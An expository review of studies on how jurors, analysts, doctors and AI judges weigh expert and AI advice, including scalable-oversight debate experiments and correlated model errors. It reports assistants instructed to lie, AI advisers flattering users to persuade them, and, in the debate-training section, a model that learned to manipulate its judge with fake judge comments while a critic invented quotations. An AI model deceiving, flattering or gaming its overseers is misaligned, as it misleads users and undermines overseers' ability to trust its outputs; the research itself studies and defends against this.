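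*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) found that cross-examination worked better when jurors could discuss it. The researchers assigned 192 students to 32 six-person juries. The students listened to a case about a worker who blamed his colon cancer on PCBs, the chemicals at issue in *Joiner*. One expert relied on a well-designed rat study and the other on a poor one, and the researchers varied which side had the better study. Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, pay and past testimony. Half also heard a lawyer explain the flaws in the poor study.

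Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after deliberating:

| What jurors heard in cross-examination | Stronger expert | Weaker expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only credentials, pay and past testimony | 4.6, then 4.8 | 4.9, then 4.4 |
| The flaws in the weaker study as well | 4.5, then 5.1 | 4.5, then 3.5 |

With the informed cross-examination, the ratings moved apart, whereas general scepticism would have lowered both. The gap opened almost entirely during deliberation. But the lawyers never attacked the stronger expert's methods. In a real trial, both experts would probably face such attacks, and the jurors would have to work out which criticisms were fair.

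About 80% of the jurors' comments on the experts concerned the research itself. Surprisingly, juries that spent relatively more time on matters such as credentials and pay were more likely to agree on the verdict that the better study supported. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who already favoured the stronger expert used these points to persuade others who were less interested in the science. The effect was barely statistically significant, and only 13 of the 32 juries reached that verdict unanimously.

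People may also recognise better evidence without consistently acting on it. In the 2021 paper *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service rated research-based testimony as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but these ratings did not lead to consistent differences in their verdicts.

### Forensic testimony

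In a simulated sexual assault trial, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about hair comparison, a technique that misled many real juries. They acquitted more often when an opposing expert explained the testimony's limits, but instructions from the judge had no effect. This is a better result for opposing experts than Levett and Kovera's. However, the hair testimony was invalid throughout, so the additional acquittals could reflect either sensitivity to its flaws or general scepticism.

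Scurich and Thompson (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations*, gave jurors at a county courthouse a hypothetical case that relied on bitemark evidence. Jurors found the expert less credible, and convicted less often, when he admitted under cross-examination that his conclusion was subjective or that he had seen irrelevant information that could have biased him. Experts could largely protect themselves by following procedures that kept such information from them.

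PCAST found that bitemark comparison fell far short of scientific validity, and keeping irrelevant information from an examiner does not change that. Jurors who reasonably give an examiner credit for avoiding bias may therefore overlook the more serious problem with the method.

### How analysts read a grade

An intelligence analyst who receives a graded report has an easier task than a juror in one respect, because somebody has already summarised the report's quality. But the grade is useful only if the analyst and the person who assigned it understand it the same way.

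Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course to translate the Admiralty grades into probabilities. They mostly agreed on the order of the grades but not on what each one meant. Their estimates of the chance that a report was true ranged from 40% to 80% if its source was graded "fairly reliable", and also if the report itself was graded "possibly true". Two commanders could therefore read the same grade and disagree about whether the report was more likely true than false.

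The captains were also supposed to treat the letter and the number as separate judgements, but about three-quarters expected them to go together. Real graders behaved similarly in an army field exercise that Samet cites, where 87% of graded reports had a matching letter and number, such as A1 or C3, and B2 alone accounted for 74%. When the number nearly always matches the letter, it adds little information. Samet suggested replacing the two scales with a single probability that the report was true, while keeping separate records of each source's reliability.

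In one of Samet's tasks, the captains read a report about each of two camps, with different grades, and decided which camp was more likely to face an attack. In another, they gave a probability for each grade. In 2025, the psychologists Kelly, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel wrote that a third of the comparisons between the two tasks were ambiguous or inconsistent. A captain might choose the camp with the A3 report and later give C1 the higher probability. Samet was more favourable, describing each captain's numerical readings as relatively consistent.

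Kelly and her colleagues ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw grades without any accompanying report and, on two occasions, rated them from 0 to 100 for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings, as they should, but the ratings also depended on the wording of the question. Analysts thought an E1 report, from an unreliable source but confirmed by others, was more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, yet they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy.

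In the new experiments, analysts were least consistent on grades such as A1 and E5, whose letter and number agree. Earlier work by Mandel and others had suggested that people read a grade less consistently when its letter and number conflict. The results may differ because the older measure tended to give lower error scores to ratings near 0 or 100, while the new one slightly penalises them. The public's results were broadly similar to the analysts', so professional experience did not seem to make much difference to how people read the grades.

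### Structured methods and common standards

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from favouring the explanation they already believe. The analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. She then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most for it.

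In 2018 Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami tested the method on 50 British analysts. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, given each tribe's size and how common certain characteristics were in it. The researchers could calculate the right probabilities with Bayes' theorem. Analysts who had trained in the method and used it were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who had no special method. In a 2019 paper, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported that trained analysts did not follow all the steps, which may explain some of the disappointing results.

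The method also discards some information. An analyst might mark a clue as consistent with two explanations even if it would turn up 90% of the time under the first and 50% of the time under the second. By Goldman's arithmetic, that clue favours the first by almost two to one. Simple statistics helped the British analysts much more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

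In their experiments on Directive 203, Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement between evaluators on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.4 is poor. Agreement was 0.29 among postgraduate students who had only read the standards, and 0.61 in another group who first spent 45 minutes discussing a practice report in small teams.

This improvement is less certain than it looks. The range of plausible values for each score included zero. The second experiment also used the reports that had produced the least agreement in the first, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat by chance. The students who rated each report together had practised in the same team, so they may have learned one another's interpretation of the standards as well as the standards. Marcoci and colleagues found that individual evaluators were still unreliable after training, and recommended that teams assess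 reports.

### Artificial tasks and combined safeguards

Most of these experiments used short summaries, and nobody's money or freedom depended on the answers. A real judge can read arguments from both sides and question the expert, and a real analyst sees the report as well as its grade. Many of the courtroom studies also come from Kovera and her collaborators and concern psychological evidence, so judges and jurors might do better with other kinds of evidence. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a 2024 review, reports that one mock trial was criticized because its cross-examination went further than a real court would allow and its jurors did not deliberate.

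Defenders of the courts can also reply that institutions combine devices, whereas experiments usually test them one at a time. The Supreme Court never expected gatekeeping to catch every flawed study, because cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions would follow. Salerno's results lend this reply some support, because jurors told the experts apart much better after an informed cross-examination and a discussion than after the cross-examination alone.

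Safeguards work best together when they catch different mistakes. If a judge misses half of all flawed studies and jurors independently miss half of those, only a quarter of the flawed studies will mislead the jury. But judges, lawyers and jurors all had trouble with confounds and experimenter bias, so their errors are correlated and a second check may add little for those flaws.

People may also scrutinize testimony less because they trust the other safeguards. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, judges' decisions to admit the testimony correlated with their confidence in jurors, cross-examination and opposing experts. Chorn and Kovera cite evidence that mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, perhaps because they assumed anything a judge admitted must be valid. A judge may therefore admit a weak study, trusting the jury to see its flaws, and the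 jury may believe it because she admitted it.

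## Experiments on people who take advice from AI

The expert in a mock trial usually follows a script. With chatbots, researchers can now let people question an adviser freely while still controlling whether its advice is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used chatbots this way in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* to test whether people stop following an adviser that keeps making mistakes.

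### A consistently wrong assistant

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day 10 size (the answer is day 9, not day 5). Participants got about half of the questions right.

The participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Depending on the participant, it defended the correct answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

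In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about it half the time. In the third, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and correct, with feedback | Sure and correct, no feedback |
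| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the assistant with the good record much more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the two rates (38% and 48%) were close enough that the gap could be chance. People trusted the assistants from the start, and feedback mainly taught them to trust the bad ones less.

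Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% of unsure people would have switched by chance, so the assistant's arguments still had some effect. Yet these participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. This result fits the distinction that Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* between trust, which is an attitude, and overreliance, which is the behavior of following advice more often than its accuracy justifies. Asking users whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how often they follow its wrong advice.

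Participants also could not tell why the assistant was wrong. The researchers had told the consistently wrong assistant to mislead participants, but those who had feedback on it thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

The participants in these three experiments were students at an American university, and nobody paid them for correct answers. They might have been more careful if mistakes had had consequences for them. They also talked to the assistant for only about a minute per question, and real assistants are not usually told to defend a wrong answer.

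### What a track record needs

These results suggest that a track record protects people only if somebody finds out the right answers and tells them. Herrmann's method of weighting advisers has the same requirement. In the experiments, feedback came immediately and nobody could dispute it. A hospital that gets biopsy results within a week could tell its doctors how often an AI system read the scans correctly. A court deciding whether a drug caused a child's disability may never find out the right answer, however many such cases it hears.

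An institution could instead test the system on questions with known answers and tell users the score. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems that the experimenters described as more accurate. Giving users a score could work where they get no feedback of their own, provided the test questions resemble the ones they ask.

But feedback can also make people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, every assistant was wrong about the last question, and participants started out 95% sure of the correct answer. Of those who had seen the assistant get four questions right, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who talked to an equally accurate assistant but didn't learn that it had been right. The participants had reason to trust the assistant, since it had just corrected them on two other answers they had felt sure about. MI5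 used the same effect when it let Garbo send the Germans true reports.

### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

The fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants received feedback throughout. Across all conversations, they ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time.

The human advisers in this experiment were other participants, who had no special knowledge and had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, so the result does not show that people would believe a chatbot over a toxicologist. On the last question, people followed an AI adviser 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% of the time if it had been right on half the earlier questions. They followed human advisers with the same records 51% and 45% of the time. A good record may have helped the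 human advisers so little because of explanations such as one adviser's claim that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".

If false answers are harder to defend than true ones, users who cannot check an answer have some protection. Jones and colleagues tested this by combining the conversations in which the adviser's earlier record could not distort the comparison. When the participant initially disagreed, AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time if they were arguing for the truth and 71% if they were not. The gap was about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident, but only about one point when they were 50% confident. People usually ask for advice on matters they are unsure about, which is where the truth had the least advantage.

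Being able to question the assistant helped somewhat. In the third experiment, when people without feedback initially disagreed with the assistant during the first four conversations, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Other participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, and true hints persuaded them no more often than false ones. But conversation also made the assistant more persuasive. On the last question, it talked 42% of people out of a correct answer, compared with 17% for a hint.

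AI advisers tended to be more persuasive when they flattered participants early in a conversation, although the experiments did not vary flattery at random. Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered questions on those subjects better at first, but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade.

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI adviser with a perfect record shifted people's confidence by an average of 82 points on the last question. Most studies of AI persuasion find smaller effects, and Jones and colleagues put the usual change at between 5 and 15 percentage points. Part of the reason for the difference is that their assistant always disagreed with people on the last question, so it had more room to change their minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large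 Language Models* (2025) found that results vary with the model, the format and the subject.

AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) cites research in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. It also cites evidence that each new generation of models is more persuasive than the last. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up a false position under questioning, but in the fourth, GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations.

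### Warnings and forced reflection

If people cannot get feedback, a system's designers can try to make them more careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of doing this on 400 people recruited online. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. By design, bad advice was about as common as good advice.

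One group saw a disclaimer that reminded them to verify the information. For another, the researchers highlighted words that the model had been less certain about when it generated them. A third group got an indirect answer, which argued for a conclusion without stating it, so that readers had to work it out themselves. This last method is a form of forced reflection. On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice behaved as follows:

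| Form of advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Indirect answer | 58% | 37% |

All three methods reduced overreliance. But people given highlighting or indirect answers also followed correct advice less often, so these two methods seem to have made them more sceptical in general. Only the disclaimer made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad, and it did not do so for the jars. Bo and colleagues made a dozen such comparisons, so one success could easily be luck.

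As with expert witnesses, such scepticism does more harm when the adviser is usually right. If the rates in the table stayed the same but the AI was right in nine out of ten disagreements, people who saw plain advice would correctly follow or reject it in 64% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who saw highlighting. If good and bad advice were equally common, the figures would be 55% and 57%. An institution that adds features to make people more sceptical of a very accurate system may therefore make its decisions worse.

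The jar experiment showed another drawback of forced reflection. Readers who got the indirect answer had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many apparently did not bother. The share who moved their estimate at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. These readers also spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the original question.

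Participants in this experiment and in those of Jones and colleagues had to answer each question before they saw any advice. Answering first is a mild form of forced reflection, so people who turn to a chatbot first may rely on it more than these participants did. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis because of a wrong suggestion from an AI system, but were more likely to do so if they saw the suggestion early. Having people commit to an answer first takes little effort and gives the institution a record of how often the advice changed their minds.

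### Sources and explanations

The easiest safeguard for an airline, hospital or employer to add to its own chatbot is a general warning that it can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed earlier experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing the kinds of cases in which a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people catch errors in three different tasks. Few of the experiments involved an organisation's own chatbot, so nobody knows how much a familiar logo adds to people's trust.

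Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish citing sources from giving explanations. In the experiments they reviewed, sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made answers easier to check. Explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without giving the reader a way to check it.

Citations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with answers and citations from an AI system called CORA. The doctors also judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with CORA's help. But when CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their correct answer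 in only 8 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 cases where none did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the misleading citations, which may have appeared on harder questions. The doctors also had good reason to pay attention to citations. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated at least one of its citations said that citation supported the answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But the doctors could not tell when a supporting citation was misleading.

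Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned the form of advice. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with help from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12 percentage points higher than those working alone. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, brought no significant improvement. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis at least 63% of the time when it came first on the list, and about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

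The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so this is weaker evidence for showing a model's reasoning than it seems. It got 80% of the cases right in that format, while its first choice on the list was right in 65%. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after statistical adjustments for this difference, but disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format. That restriction left out many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference. Whether an explanation was correct also had little effect on how often radiologists followed the diagnosis, so they may not have been checking the reasoning very closely.

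### Does expertise protect?

Professional training does not make people immune to bad AI advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

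Experience partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Among the least experienced, accuracy was 80% when the later suggestions were right and 20% when they were wrong. Among the most experienced, it was 82% and 46%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong suggestions more often, and that people defer more as advice gets harder to check.

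Experts can also rely on AI too little. Chanda and colleagues' results imply that CORA alone would have scored about 88%, compared with 83% for the doctors who used it. In the 219 cases where only the doctor or only CORA was initially right, CORA was right 171 times, but the doctors gave the correct final answer only 141 times. They would have done better to copy all of CORA's answers, as a preemptionist would recommend. But they could not have known this in advance, and the model might have seen the questions during training because they came from existing test collections.

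Other trials suggest that this was not unusual. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors working with AI. Two found that the AI improved the doctors' results, but none found that doctors using it clearly outperformed the AI working alone. In another experiment, deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and images meant to explain the advice did not restore their accuracy.

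*Man and machine* (2026) reviews evidence on how judges use algorithms that estimate, for instance, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In one trial of such an algorithm, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they were good at using information it lacked. But judges who overrule an algorithm are not necessarily correcting its mistakes. In a study of sentencing, the defendant's race, age and employment helped predict when judges would depart from the recommendation. Judges might also respond differently to a chatbot, because it can reply to their objections and an algorithm that only gives a score cannot.

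### Advice in ordinary use

Doctors may be less easily influenced in a clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is some evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it also means that any good advice it gave had no visible effect on those decisions.

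People without professional training may check AI advice less. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) covers 153 descriptions, posted on Reddit, of using AI for real legal problems. A minority of the posters reported checking the advice, for example by asking a second model or other Reddit users, though others may have checked without saying so.

More than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who answered a survey in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% had used AI for legal research. A judge can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, but it takes much longer to establish that a chatbot has left out the most important precedent.

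## Experiments in which a weaker judge oversees a stronger AI

Most of the people in the experiments on AI advice had some chance of finding the right answer themselves. AI developers train models partly on grades from people or other models, and these graders may soon lack that chance if the models they grade come to know more than they do. Researchers have studied this problem on a small scale by choosing questions whose answers they know but the judge cannot easily work out, then measuring how often the judge answers correctly with different kinds of help.

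Some researchers hide information from the judge, for example by letting only the AI read the story that the questions are about. Others choose a judge with less skill, such as a smaller model or a person with no training in the subject. They then compare several conditions:

- The judge answers alone.
- In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer. In the standard version, the researchers choose the answer, and it is wrong half the time.
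- In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it produced itself.
- In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of the judge.

A judge who always accepted a standard consultant's answer would be right only half the time, so consultancy is easy to beat. Debate can therefore outperform consultancy without improving on the judge answering alone.

### The first results

Two experiments in 2022 found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results with human debaters who had read a text that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single human consultant. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultation, a difference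 that could be due to chance. Dishonest human consultants often fooled the judges, but GPT-4 defended wrong answers badly, so judges had little need for an opponent to expose them.

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, again using hidden texts, debate between AIs raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Judges were also more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which a single adviser's skill had the opposite effect. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

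Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind group led by Zachary Kenton replaced the human judges with weaker models and added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything relevant but might not understand it. Debate still beat standard consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting the hidden text. This fits the economists' finding that opposing experts help most when they have evidence they can show.

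### Newer debaters and different judges

Debate has since helped some judges who start out with false beliefs. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and recruited participants so that about half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a related point, such as what American policy on supersonic aviation was in the 1970s. The share of people who chose the right answer rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Among people who heard a single consultant instead, it went from 51% to 49%.

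This is weaker support for debate than the title suggests, because guessing would have been right 50% of the time and the groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference between their final scores. Human judges did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reaching 70% after debates. Debate also beat consultancy for all five kinds of judge in that study, four of which were AI models.

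In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges with no planted beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, but the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

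| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% | 65% | 14 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% | 59% | none detected |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% | 52% | none detected |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% | 13% | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% | 29% | 16 points |

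The first gain shrank to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the argument instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues sampled the smaller gpt-oss model's correct verdicts and found that it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Mock jurors may likewise scrutinise evidence less when they assume that a trial judge has already screened it.

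Where debate worked, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. They had become more sensitive to errors, whereas opposing experts often just made mock jurors more sceptical. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not help as much as a critic, so extra computing power does not fully explain the benefit. There were only five pairings, so the explanation needs testing on others.

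### When the judge falls further behind

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and still benefited, so the judge's weakness alone does not explain the results in the table. But oversight generally gets harder as the gap between the judge and the AI widens. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one, and found that oversight succeeded less often in all four as the overseen model grew stronger. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, and estimated that with a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of the other games, which included finding a deliberately hidden flaw in a program.

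Weak judges may also need a different procedure from stronger ones. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. The weakest judges did about 6% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. The procedure resembles the joint report in Australian hot-tubbing, and in both, advisers who share a mistake can agree on it.

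Judging is harder during training, because the model has thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The model soon learned to manipulate the judge. By about 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained fake comments from the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

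The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

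When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the model learned to manipulate it faster. The critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made it nearly as accurate with the weakened judge as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The critic also needed a strict word limit, because in early trials it won almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues think an unrestrained critic will probably learn to exploit the judge. Their results are encouraging for mathematics, but a judge may find it much harder to recognise a bad argument about policy or medicine.

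### AI debaters and hired experts

Opposing experts in a lawsuit may have trained in different places and worked with different data, and each side's lawyers have looked for someone who disagrees with the other side. In the experiments by Carro, Elasky and Kenton and their colleagues, both debaters were the same model, trained on the same text, so if one accepted a false claim, the other probably would too.

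This problem does not show up in many debate experiments, because the researchers know the right answer and assign it to one of the debaters. An institution with a real question cannot do that. Both answers it puts up for debate might be wrong, or a model might defend the right answer badly because it believes the other one. The critics tested by Elasky and colleagues are closer to real use because they could agree with the solution. Most of their errors were accepting wrong solutions rather than inventing faults in right ones, so a critic's failure to object is weak evidence that an answer is right.

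Two copies of a model have some advantages over hired experts. They are equally skilled and cost the same, so neither side is left with a weaker expert, as Anthony Ray Hinton was. An institution can also rerun the debate with the speaking order reversed. Copies may share mistakes, but so may human experts, as the FBI's hair examiners did.

### How often models make the same mistakes

An institution might avoid some shared faults by consulting models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have done so 33% of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

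Part of this overlap may arise just because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people might make the same mistakes. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Checking whether models agree is therefore less useful for finding the remaining mistakes when the models are more accurate.

These shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84%, below the best single model's 91%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

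In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of r, their panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

votes, or about 2.2 in this case. More judges would barely help, because at the same correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to fail together on fewer than one.

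The same correlation makes a second opinion weaker evidence in Goldman's arithmetic. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and two advisers who are each right 80% of the time both endorse it. If their errors are independent, the probability that the claim is true rises to 94%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they are both right 70% of the time and both wrong 10% of the time, so the probability rises to only about 87%.

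A related problem is that an AI reviewer will approve a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their right answers as wrong. A reviewer may also be easier to mislead when the other model's mistake resembles its own. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer that it already finds plausible.

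Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that choosing a more accurate reviewer can matter more than choosing a more different one. Suppose two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both will accept the same 1% of false claims when their errors are independent, and about 4.2% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

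Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. The correlation between paired models was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

Using different models seems to help when AI judges discuss a case. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges and instructed some of them to hold false beliefs. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one only 9% of the time. In panels that mixed models, the figures were 11% and 28%, and discussion made the panels more accurate.

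### Asking fresh copies and checking for contradictions

A questioner can ask an AI system the same question again in a fresh session, reword it, change the order of the options or ask about the opposite claim. If the answers are inconsistent, the system is probably unsure or reacting to something irrelevant. The questioner learns less from consistent answers, because a model that has learned a falsehood will mostly repeat it.

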